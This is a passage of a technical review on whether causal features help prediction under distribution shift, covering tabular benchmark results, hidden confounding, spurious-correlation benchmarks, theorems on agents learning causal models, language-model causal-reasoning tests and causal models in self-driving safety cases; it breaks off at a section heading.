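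For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees (such as XGBoost), neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tried 50 settings per method and chose among them using only data from the training domains. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison.

On all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, allowing for sampling error. The models with arguably causal features also did at least as well on every task as those with only causal features. On seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer.

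Whatever their starting accuracy, models using only causal features rarely lost less of it in a new domain than models using every feature. On seven tasks, the models with every feature lost significantly less. The causal model lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where it gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

The advantage varied a lot between tasks. For income, accuracy in the new domain ranged from roughly 60% to 80% across the feature groups and a constant guess. For diabetes, it ranged only from about 82.5% to 83.5%, because most people don't have diabetes and no model was good at finding those who do. Averaging the accuracy for people with and without diabetes gives only about 55% for the best models, compared with 50% for guessing. Using every feature therefore scored highest on diabetes, but the result is little evidence about which features to trust.

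Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models using only these features did no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks. A developer relying on the worst-case theorem would expect the opposite and drop them.

Methods that search for causes didn't help either. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), risk extrapolation (REx) and three related methods never did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause on only one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm did so on four of 14. For unemployment, one of the causes PC returned was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is surely a result of unemployment.

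Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random sets of features on each of 14 tasks, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. All of these sets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, even though it is a cause of the answer. This may be because schools differ in which skills they teach well, so the skill's effect on the answer varies from school to school.

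### What the comparison could test

Nastl and Hardt dispute how often the theorem's assumptions hold in data like these, not the theorem itself. They think defenders of causal methods now have to provide real datasets on which those methods succeed. They also acknowledge that they probably misclassified some features, that the tables may lack important causes, and that hidden variables may confound the causes the tables contain.

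Missing causes are the most serious of these problems. The causal group for income consists of age, sex, race and birthplace, and leaves out education and occupation. The theorem requires all the direct causes, so its guarantee does not cover this group.

The arguably causal group should be closer to the full set of causes, and its results were also much closer to those of the models with every feature. On 15 of the 16 tasks, the loss of accuracy in the new domain was indistinguishable from that of the models with every feature. But this comparison was often unlikely to show a difference, because the two sets of features overlapped so much. In five tasks, at least 85% of all the features were arguably causal, and in one of them, predicting sepsis, 39 of the 40 were.

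The theory could therefore still hold for a complete set of causes. But that is of little help to a developer, who usually can't obtain a complete set and has to choose among sets like these.

Nastl and Hardt offer a reason why using every feature might work. If a new domain contains the same kinds of people as the original domain, but in different proportions, the same classifier is best in both. This is correct if people of the same kind share all their recorded features and have the same chance of each outcome. It can fail if an unrecorded cause of illness is more common in the new domain, because people there are then more likely to be ill than people with identical records in the original domain.

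They also point out that the results would not surprise social scientists. A real causal relation can depend on circumstances missing from the data. For example, smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

### Hidden confounders as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues think such unrecorded circumstances explain the whole pattern. A state's economic policies, for instance, may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. When such a confounder changes between domains, other features can improve predictions by serving as proxies for it, as tobacco stains did for smoking in the earlier example.

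They support this with a formula based on mutual information. I(A; B) is the average reduction in uncertainty about B from learning A. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. I(A; B | C) is the same quantity for someone who already knows C. Let Y be the target, Ŷ the prediction, E the domain, and φ the features that the model extracts from its inputs. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − ½ I(φ; E | Y) + ½ I(Y; E) + ½ I(φ; E) − ½ I(Y; E | φ) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

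| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I(φ; Y \| E) | What the features reveal about the target within a domain |
| I(φ; E \| Y) | How much the features vary between domains among cases with the same target |
| I(Y; E) | How much the target's distribution varies between domains |
| I(φ; E) | How much the features' distribution varies between domains |
| I(Y; E \| φ) | How much the relation between features and target varies between domains |
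| I(φ; Y \| Ŷ) | What the features reveal about the target that the prediction fails to use |

This follows from the definitions. The information that φ gives about Y overall, minus what it gives within domains, equals both I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y) and I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ). Averaging the two expressions gives the middle four terms, and the last term subtracts the information that the model extracts but doesn't use. Because I(φ; E) has a positive sign, forcing features to carry no information about the domain, as some methods do, can be harmful.

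Reddy and colleagues then claim that the middle four terms cancel if a hidden variable confounds the features with the target and the features are either all causes or all effects of the target. In that case, only information within domains would matter, so they recommend that models learn each domain's own relationships.

The terms don't always cancel. Suppose there are two equally large hospitals, and one is near a factory that exposes people to a toxin and also makes them ill in other ways. At that hospital, 90% of patients have been exposed, and the disease affects 90% of exposed patients and 80% of the others. At the second hospital, 10% have been exposed, and the disease affects 20% of exposed patients and 10% of the others. Within each hospital, exposure gives less than 0.01 bits of information about the disease. Across the two together, it gives 0.34 bits, mostly because it indicates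 which hospital the patient attends. The four terms therefore add up to about 0.34 bits.

The evidence that hidden confounding is common in these datasets also has problems. Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of shift on eight of the datasets, found all four in each, and inferred that hidden confounders were changing. But differences between states' populations and food stamp rules could produce the same pattern without a hidden confounder.

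Some of the measurements also can't be right. On seven of the eight datasets, the estimate of how much the relation between features and target varies is about 2 bits, but a yes-or-no target can carry at most 1 bit of information. For hospital readmission, the other three estimates imply a value of about 0.08 bits.

The accuracy figures are more useful. This table sets XGBoost's averages in new domains, given earlier, beside its averages in the training domains:

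| Features | Training domains | New domain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

Adding the arguable causes also cut the loss by about three points, and adding the remaining features barely changed it. We would expect this if the smallest group did badly because it lacked important causes. The result fits the general idea that unrecorded variables explain the poor performance, even though the theorem about cancelling terms doesn't hold.

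It doesn't help the methods that search for stable relations. With every feature, IRM averaged 64.9% in the new domain and REx 63.1%, over a few random settings rather than carefully tuned ones. In a follow-up from the same group, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that boosted trees handle shifts in hidden confounders better than methods designed for new domains.

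### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

A different reply is that most benchmarks don't contain the problem that causal methods are meant to solve. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions that a shift must meet before it can reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations. According to an earlier paper from the group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the spurious correlation has to reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to the noise.

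The two-feature example shows why. Suppose several developers train models on data where g = 1, where g is how strongly the disease affects the symptom score. Each model weights the symptom by b and exposure by 1 − b, with b differing between models.

| Weight on the symptom | Error in training (g = 1) | Error at g = 0.8 | Error at g = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.88 |
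| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 3.5 |

At g = 0.8, the models rank in the same order as in training, so a benchmark with this shift would show accuracy on the line, and the developer who relied most on the symptom would score highest. The order reverses when g is zero or below, as at g = −1. Only a benchmark with this kind of reversal can show whether a method avoids the symptom when it should.

Salaudeen and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on the line as a sign that a benchmark is unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They found it in most of the leading datasets. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), these included many of the image datasets in DomainBed and in WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring shifts. However, the team found that spurious correlations were a concern in Civil Comments, a set of public comments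 that models classify as toxic or not.

Colored MNIST meets the condition by design when the test domain reverses the link between colour and label. The choice of training domains also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes adding a training domain to this task. The gap between accuracy in the reversed domain and accuracy elsewhere became much smaller when colour was misleading in the added domain too, but remained large when the added domain had the usual colour correlation.

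This explains why standard training can perform best on DomainBed without being robust to a reversed correlation. But other factors, such as the noisy labels that Sanyal and colleagues studied, can also move a benchmark off the line, so being off it doesn't prove that a benchmark is suitable.

Keeping only the datasets on which standard training fails also risks circular reasoning, because those datasets can show which methods help after a harmful shift but not how common such shifts are. Nastl and Hardt used existing datasets with their usual domains, so their results are better evidence of how common harmful shifts are. At least two of their tasks did include shifts in anti-causal features, since a model that used only those features did extremely badly in the new domain.

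### Failures that an average conceals

A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many cases on which a model with higher overall accuracy does worse. Suppose a new hospital has 800 patients for whom a shortcut works and 200 for whom it fails. A model that relies on the shortcut gets 95% of the first group right and 40% of the second, for an average of 84%. A model that mostly ignores it gets 85% and 75%, for an average of 83%. The first model has the higher average, which doesn't show that it gets 70 more of the 200 patients wrong.

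Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups without knowing in advance what the shortcut was. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from those domains.
2. Record which models get each example in the new domain right.
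3. Fix the size of the subset, and search for the examples on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with accuracy in the training domains. The search gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.
4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

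| Dataset | Examples in the new domain | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Object photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Photographs, art and sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

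In the most striking case, the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all the images from the new hospital system but −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. The subset had about the same proportion of healthy patients as the full set, but a higher proportion of patients with certain conditions of the lung lining.

A search for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the method does more than collect difficult images. When Salaudeen and colleagues searched with some families of neural network and checked with others, the negative correlation weakened but did not disappear.

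These controls show that the pattern is real, but spurious correlations may not account for all of it. Mislabelled images could contribute, because a better model will more often be marked wrong on them. Testing the images that models most often get wrong doesn't rule this out, since those include both mislabelled images and correctly labelled ones that are hard. Salaudeen and colleagues had detailed patient information for the X-rays, but for most datasets they couldn't reliably say what the selected examples had in common.

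The finding gives a hospital good reason to distrust an average, whatever the cause. It is weaker support for causal prediction, because the experiment didn't test whether a model built on causes would do better on the selected patients. General-purpose models that handle images and text did show a positive correlation on the selected examples, between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because those models may have been trained on the same public datasets, or both domains may be equally unlike their training data.

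### Where causal methods have won

The clearest gains come from experiments in which researchers built the shortcut themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests IRM on three text datasets, each with three kinds of shortcut, which arose from the label, from a confounder or from how the researchers selected the examples. When the shortcut reversed, IRM beat standard training (ERM) in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On the training distribution, it did worse than ERM by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

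This is much better than IRM's recent results on images. It shows the trade-off that the theory predicts, and that the kind of shortcut matters less than one might fear. But the researchers knew that the correlation would reverse, which a developer usually doesn't know.

IRM's advantage over ERM can be small even when the data contain a built-in shortcut. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that, on a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training images, IRM scored 72% in the new domain and ERM 69%. With 2,000 images, they scored 91% and 90%, close to the 93% of a model trained on grey images. The paper suggests that a spurious correlation is easiest to remove when the misleading signal is simple and changes a lot, as colour does here. In DomainBed, the changes are often subtle and affect many aspects of an image.

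Examples from natural data are harder to find. Nastl and Hardt point to two from medicine that might favour causal modelling. In the first, researchers trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 to predict deaths in hospital, then tested them on later years. Accuracy dropped sharply when the hospital changed its record system in 2008, but it dropped much less if experts had first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts.

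Nastl and Hardt say this may support causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relations. But there is a simpler explanation. If a new system stores the same blood test under a different name, merging the two columns restores the lost performance without anyone having to decide what causes death.

The second example is a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors hoped to use it to choose which patients to treat at home. In the data, patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who trusted the model would have sent some of these patients home.

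Selecting causal features would not have prevented this mistake. Asthma affects the chance of dying, both directly and through the treatment it leads to, so a model limited to causes would keep it. But the treatment changes, so the developer needs to model what would happen to asthma patients without intensive care, and the records contain little evidence about that. This example supports causal reasoning about a decision much more than choosing predictors by their causal role.

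### Designing a fairer test

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, set three requirements for a benchmark. Standard training must do worse on some groups than on others. Different methods must get different scores. It must also rank methods similarly to other benchmarks on which spurious correlations cause similar difficulty.

They measure that difficulty by training a standard model and one that gives more weight to small groups, then comparing how well they perform on the worst-off group. Of the established benchmarks they tested, one with altered image backgrounds met none of the requirements, and a language benchmark called MultiNLI failed the third. Which method performs best can depend on the benchmark. The best method on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, was second worst on another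 image benchmark, NICO++.

These requirements would help researchers compare remedies, but a test of causal predictors must meet two more. The table must include most of the target's real causes, or the causal model will fail for lack of information, as it did on many of the 16 tasks. Researchers also need an independent reason to think that something other than the target's own mechanism changed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A new record system or a change in who qualifies for a benefit could also work, provided it doesn't change how the target arises.

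Researchers should decide which features count as causes before they see any results from the new domain. They should compare the causal model with well-tuned boosted trees trained on every feature, and report results for groups of patients as well as the overall average.

They would also need to choose the new domains without regard to whether standard training fails there, because the best predictor depends on how often harmful shifts happen. Suppose the symptom in the two-feature example works as usual (g = 1) in most new clinics but reverses (g = −1) in a fraction p of them. The mixed predictor's expected error is 0.5(1 − p) + 3.5p = 0.5 + 3p, and the causal predictor's is always 1. The causal predictor therefore has a lower average error only if the symptom reverses in more than one in six clinics.

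## Do capable models learn causal structure without being told to?

A capable enough model might learn causal structure even if its developer can't write down a causal graph or find one by comparing domains. A theorem partly supports this by showing that any agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. However, the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such agents. Recent tests suggest that language models have learned a lot about causes but use this knowledge unreliably.

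### The theorem about robust agents

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff. The payoff depends on the decision and on variables in the environment, some of which the agent may not see. Each domain is the environment after an intervention on these variables, and the agent knows what the intervention was. The agent's regret in a domain is the best possible average payoff there minus the agent's own average payoff.

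The theorem covers every local intervention, meaning one that changes a variable without reference to the others, such as fixing its value or adding 1 to it. It also covers mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random with known probabilities. If an agent has no regret under any of these, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the payoff.

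The proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis, and that no single decision is best under every distribution. The result has exceptions, but they require finely tuned parameter values, for example ones that make a variable change the payoff's variance but never its average.

The toxin example, where the disease affects 80% of exposed people and 20% of others, shows how the proof works. A doctor must decide whether to treat someone from the district without examining them. Treating an ill person earns 3 points, treating a healthy person loses 2, and doing nothing scores 0. If the chance of disease is P, treatment earns 3P − 2(1 − P) = 5P − 2 points on average, so a perfect doctor treats when P is above 40%.

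An observer who sees only the doctor's choices can work out what the doctor knows about exposure:

1. Tell the doctor that somebody has exposed everyone. The doctor treats.
2. Say instead that this happened with probability q, and that otherwise somebody cured everyone. Lower q until the doctor stops treating.
3. At the switching point, q times the chance of disease under exposure equals 0.4. If the doctor switches at q = 0.5, that chance is 80%.
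4. Repeat with a district where nobody is exposed. The doctor now does nothing, so the alternative has to be giving everyone the disease. If p is the chance of disease without exposure, the switch comes when qp + (1 − q) = 0.4. A switch at q = 0.75 means that p is 20%.

The two chances differ, so exposure affects the disease. The same records also fit a model in which ill people take a remedy that contains the toxin. If that model were true, a perfect doctor would treat in both districts and switch to doing nothing at q = 0.8 in each, which implies a 50% chance of disease with or without exposure.

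A doctor with a little regret may switch slightly early or late. If the regret is at most 0.1 points, the switch in step 2 could come anywhere from q = 0.475 to q = 0.525, and the observer would estimate the chance as somewhere from 76% to 84%. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the error in the estimate grows in proportion to it, though weak causal effects may be impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret.

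Low regret is a stricter standard than the stable error of a causal predictor. In the two-feature example, the causal predictor uses only the exposure X₁ and has an error of 1 for every g, the strength of the disease's effect on the symptom. At g = −1, the best predictor has an error of 0.5, so the causal predictor has a regret of 0.5. The best predictor for any g gives X₁ a weight of 1/(1 + g²) and the symptom a weight of g/(1 + g²). Dividing the second weight by the first gives g, so a predictor that is best in every domain must contain the symptom's mechanism. A developer can build the causal predictor without knowing that mechanism.

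### Many goals and unknown domains

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The agent sees the whole state of the environment, and its actions change that state. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal the probability P of each outcome of each action, with an error of at most

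√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again relies on a switching point. For example, an agent could choose between trying to make an action work more than k times in n attempts and trying to make it work at most k times. The k at which it switches goals shows roughly how often it expects the action to work. If the action works 80% of the time and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error in this estimate is about 6 percentage points for n = 101 and 2 points for n = 1,001. Agents that optimize only for the next step do not need such a model.

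In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues still recovered the environment's probabilities with low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to less general agents and to agents that see only part of the environment.

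An agent that handles many goals may still lack the causal knowledge it needs for new domains. If two variables change in the same time step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which affects the other, but it needs to know once somebody intervenes on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new domains requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

Both theorems assume that the agent knows which domain or goal it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to infer the domain from experience. It proves that if two domains require different actions in the same situation, a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between them. If the memory is also enough to predict the value of certain test goals, somebody could decode from it what each action does.

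They tested this in a simulated corridor that leads to a fork. The agent knows whether to take the upper or lower arm, but in half the domains the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and it doesn't know whether its own are.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Three kinds of memory | 75% to 88% |
| No memory, but knows the domain | 100% |
| Memory, and knows the domain | 78% |

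Yamin and colleagues could not tell from an agent's memory which domain the agent was in when it first reached the fork, but they could at least 97% of the time after it had tried an arm and come back.

The table also shows that trained agents can do worse than their information allows. The theorem explains why an agent without memory can't do well in both domains, but it could have scored 50% by guessing, so its 19% reflects a failure of training. The last agent had all the information it needed and still failed about a fifth of the time.

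### What the training data must contain

Richens and Everitt warn that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't mean that training will produce one. The toxin table fits more than one causal model, so a learner with only that table can't have low regret under every intervention on exposure, however capable it is. The theorem therefore gives reason to hope that models trained on passive records will learn causal structure, but it equally limits how robust they can be when those records fit more than one causal model.

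Large language models may escape this limit because their training data include reports of interventions. A model trained only on the headache survey would link aspirin to longer headaches, but one trained on medical papers could also read that a randomised trial found the opposite. Text also contains records of people changing a line of code and seeing what happens. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that such data remain interventional even when the model reads about the experiment instead of running it.

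"Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models" tested whether an agent could learn to experiment by imitating an expert. Each task had five variables with a new causal graph. The expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then chose the best way to increase a target variable. The agent trained only on records of the expert's actions, in which variable D never affected variable E. On test graphs where D was an important cause of E, the agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Observing the variables without experimenting wasn't enough.

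Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four examples in its prompt covered two of these properties, and it could generalise to the third only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

Passive training can produce something like a causal model even without explanations. Richens and Everitt describe a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. But Othello is a favourable case because its rules are simple and game records show the players' actions.

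So language models don't learn only from observational data. But text covers only what people have tried and reported, and may not include how one hospital records a symptom. Training on a text also doesn't guarantee that a model learns what it describes. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models were no better at causal reasoning about material that had appeared in their training data, though it notes that models may need to see a text more than 100 times to memorise it reliably.

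### Tests of causal reasoning

Language models are good at finding causal relations that a text describes. On *METER* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro identified them with 93.5% accuracy, and people with 95.8%. Questions about what would have happened if something had been different are harder, with Qwen3-Next-Thinking scoring 72.5% and people 91.0%.

Memorization can inflate scores on well-known problems. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models could reconstruct the arrows of widely used causal graphs from variable names alone.

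CLADDER, a program released in 2023, generates new questions instead of reusing old ones. Each describes a causal graph, gives some probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether an intervention would make an outcome more likely. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, show that these scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning. A random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using superficial features of the questions. A model can answer many of the questions by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". Removing the graph and background lowered the scores of five leading language models by at most 4.2 percentage points. When Clarke and colleagues removed probabilities that the models needed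 to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

They think the models probably learned CLADDER's patterns from published copies of its questions. That may be right, but their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that CLADDER can't distinguish reasoning from shortcuts. If two numbers are usually enough to determine the answer, even a model that reasons well doesn't need the graph. A lucky guess without the numbers also doesn't show how a model uses them when it has them.

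The instability of the answers is harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but was wrong almost every time after Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On CounterBench, a similar benchmark with abstract variable names, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. But the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1% there, so CounterBench also has patterns that predict its answers. The language models apparently weren't using the patterns that the random forest used.

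Simulated experiments are a better test because a model can't remember the answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, created laboratories with three to seven variables and a new causal model each time. The language model sees some earlier measurements, can adjust the properties of one crystal, and must predict the resonance frequency of another crystal that follows the same equations. It also has to state the causal graph. These are the results for GPT-5.2 with six variables:

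| Evidence | Correct predictions | F1 score of the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and its own experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

The better predictions came with the worse graph. This makes sense because the second crystal follows the same equations as the first, so the model needs only a formula for the frequency. A high score when the data distribution has not shifted is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the causal structure.

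Yang and colleagues also gave the smaller GPT-5-mini the results of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it run its own. With four variables, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its causal graphs got worse, so the results helped it predict but not learn the structure. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the allowed experiments unused. Making the model check its hypothesis against its own data before answering raised accuracy from 48% to 60%.

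Conventional methods can still recover causal graphs better than language models. On the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), where language models also choose interventions, the best language model had an F1 score of 31.7%, compared with 42.7% for a method based on the PC algorithm and 23.6% for a random baseline.

### Training on causal simulators

If ordinary text doesn't teach enough causal reasoning, developers could generate more suitable data. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had GPT-5 write causal models as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or about what would have happened otherwise.

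Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, attempted questions about programs whose variables had nonsense names, and was trained on its solutions that reached the right answer. The programs had two variables at first, then four, six and eight. This progression worked better than training on the same number of questions about only the smallest or only the largest programs. The model was then tested on new programs, including some about medicine, a subject the training programs hadn't covered.

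| Model | Nonsense variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The training more than doubled the first score and also improved results in medicine. However, the newer and slightly larger Qwen3-4B did better than the trained model on the medical programs without this training, so general progress in language models may matter as much as causal training. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much from programs it had written itself as from programs written by GPT-5.

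The prompt always contained the whole causal model, so these scores measure how well a language model works out the consequences of mechanisms it has been given. A hospital usually doesn't know the mechanisms. Astorga and colleagues also caution that a model can score better without having learned relations that stay the same in every setting.

### Answering causal questions and using the answers

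A model can answer questions about causal relationships correctly but not use those relationships in its predictions, in which case its correct answers don't make it more robust. In the clinic example, a new treatment that suppresses coughing lowers the chance of disease given a cough from 67% to 33%. A language model might correctly explain that the treatment stops the cough without curing the disease, but still predict a 67% risk for patients who cough.

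*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports a related problem in 40 cases based on real policy research. Language models could use causal knowledge, but failed when doing so meant overriding an intuitive answer.

A good model should still use the cough before the treatment arrives, but it must change its predictions by the right amount when the mechanism behind the cough changes. None of the benchmarks above measures this adjustment directly.

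The theorem's proof suggests a way to measure whether a language model has learned causal structure. Researchers could give the model records from a simulated system with meaningless variable names, describe an intervention, and ask for a decision with a known payoff. By varying the mixture of interventions and finding where the decision switches, they could infer the causal model behind its decisions without asking about causes. If the decision switched back and forth, no single causal model would explain it. Otherwise, they could compare the inferred causal model with the true one and test whether it predicts the language model's decisions under new interventions. They could also ask causal questions separately to check whether the answers match the decisions.

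To find out what training contributes, researchers could train identical networks on text about simulated worlds, including reports of interventions for some networks but not others. Some of these worlds should share the same observational data but have different causal models, so that a network could distinguish them only by using the reports. The tests should also include unannounced changes, because a hospital may not know that a symptom now indicates something different.

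## Does a causal model strengthen a safety case?

A developer who wants approval for a self-driving car has to persuade others that it will rarely cause harm, including in conditions nobody has tested. Test driving can support this claim, but it requires enormous distances and provides little evidence about conditions that differ from the test. Causal models could help with both problems, although researchers have proposed this much more often than they have demonstrated it.

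### What test driving can show

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its car has at most one collision per 3.85 million km. Assume that the car only just misses this target, and that every kilometre carries the same small risk regardless of what happened on the others. The chance of driving d million km without a collision is then very nearly e^(−d/3.85), which falls to 5% when

d = 3.85 × ln 20 = 11.5.

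A car that misses the target therefore has at most a 5% chance of driving 11.5 million km without a collision. (The common shortcut of multiplying by three gives 11.6 million.) If the car does collide, the manufacturer needs a longer test to make the same claim, and a good car can easily fail:

| Collisions allowed | Distance needed | Chance that a car twice as safe as the target passes |
|---|---|---|
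| 0 | 11.5 million km | 22% |
| 1 | 18.3 million km | 31% |
| 5 | 40.5 million km | 57% |

The calculation assumes that the kilometres driven are independent. Suppose instead that the car never collides in mild winters and collides at twice the target rate in severe ones, which are equally common. If all the testing happens in one winter, the chance of no collision in 11.5 million km is about 50% instead of 5%. Because the kilometres share a cause, they provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent kilometres, as with many images from a single scanner.

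It also assumes that conditions stay the same. Suppose the car has one collision per 10 million km in clear weather and one per 500,000 km in fog. If 1% of test driving is in fog, the car averages one collision per 8.4 million km and easily meets the target. If customers do 10% of their driving in fog, it averages one per 3.4 million km and misses the target.

New software can change the collision rate too. Åsljung notes in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2022) that fatal accidents may happen less than once per 100 million km, and that driving such distances before every release isn't practical. By the calculation above, each release would need about 300 million km of driving without a death.

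Statisticians can reduce the test-driving distance needed without a causal model by studying near-collisions. They score how close each situation came to a collision, fit a distribution to the most extreme scores, and extrapolate to actual collisions. Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that this needs less data than other statistical methods, but that the choice of score strongly affects the estimated collision rate. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies the approach to field data from Volvo cars.

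Estimating risk from near-collisions improves on counting collisions. But the estimate still describes only the conditions in which the cars drove, and the method works only if near-collisions resemble the collisions that matter. A car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all, for example, might have few near-collisions of that kind to analyze.

### Operating conditions as linked variables

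A system's operational design domain, or operating domain, is the range of conditions in which it is approved to work. Engineers often write it as a list of limits, such as the heaviest rain and poorest visibility allowed. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) say that some of these ranges are obvious, but that the links between conditions can be almost impossible to define in advance.

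The causal links matter because one condition can cause several failures at once. Suppose that when a pedestrian steps into the road, a car hits them only if it detects them late and takes unusually long to stop. Rain makes both failures more likely, and 10% of these emergencies happen in rain.

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Late detection | 1% | 5% |
| Long stop | 1% | 10% |
| Both, if independent given the weather | 0.01% | 0.5% |

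Across all weather, late detections happen 1.4% of the time and long stops 1.9%. Multiplying these figures gives a collision risk of 0.027% per emergency. Averaging the last row of the table gives the correct figure, 0.059%, which is more than twice as high.

A causal graph with arrows from rain to both failures also lets the developer express a shift as an intervention. In a city where 40% of emergencies happen in rain, the risk would be 0.6 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 0.5%, or about 0.21%. The developer can calculate this without waiting for collisions, because late detections and long stops are common enough to measure on a test track. The best argument for putting a causal model in a safety case is that the developer can measure several more common events instead of one very rare one. The calculation assumes that rain affects cameras and brakes in the new city as it did on the track, and that the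 two failures are independent once we know the weather.

A causal model can also help a monitor infer conditions that no sensor measures. Suppose there is ice on 2% of a route, and the wheels slip on 60% of icy stretches and 1% of others. After a slip, Bayes' rule gives a 55% chance of ice, and the car can slow down. On a colder route with ice on 20% of the road, a slip would mean a 94% chance of ice. If the slip rates stay the same, the developer only has to update how common ice is.

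### Deriving requirements from a graph

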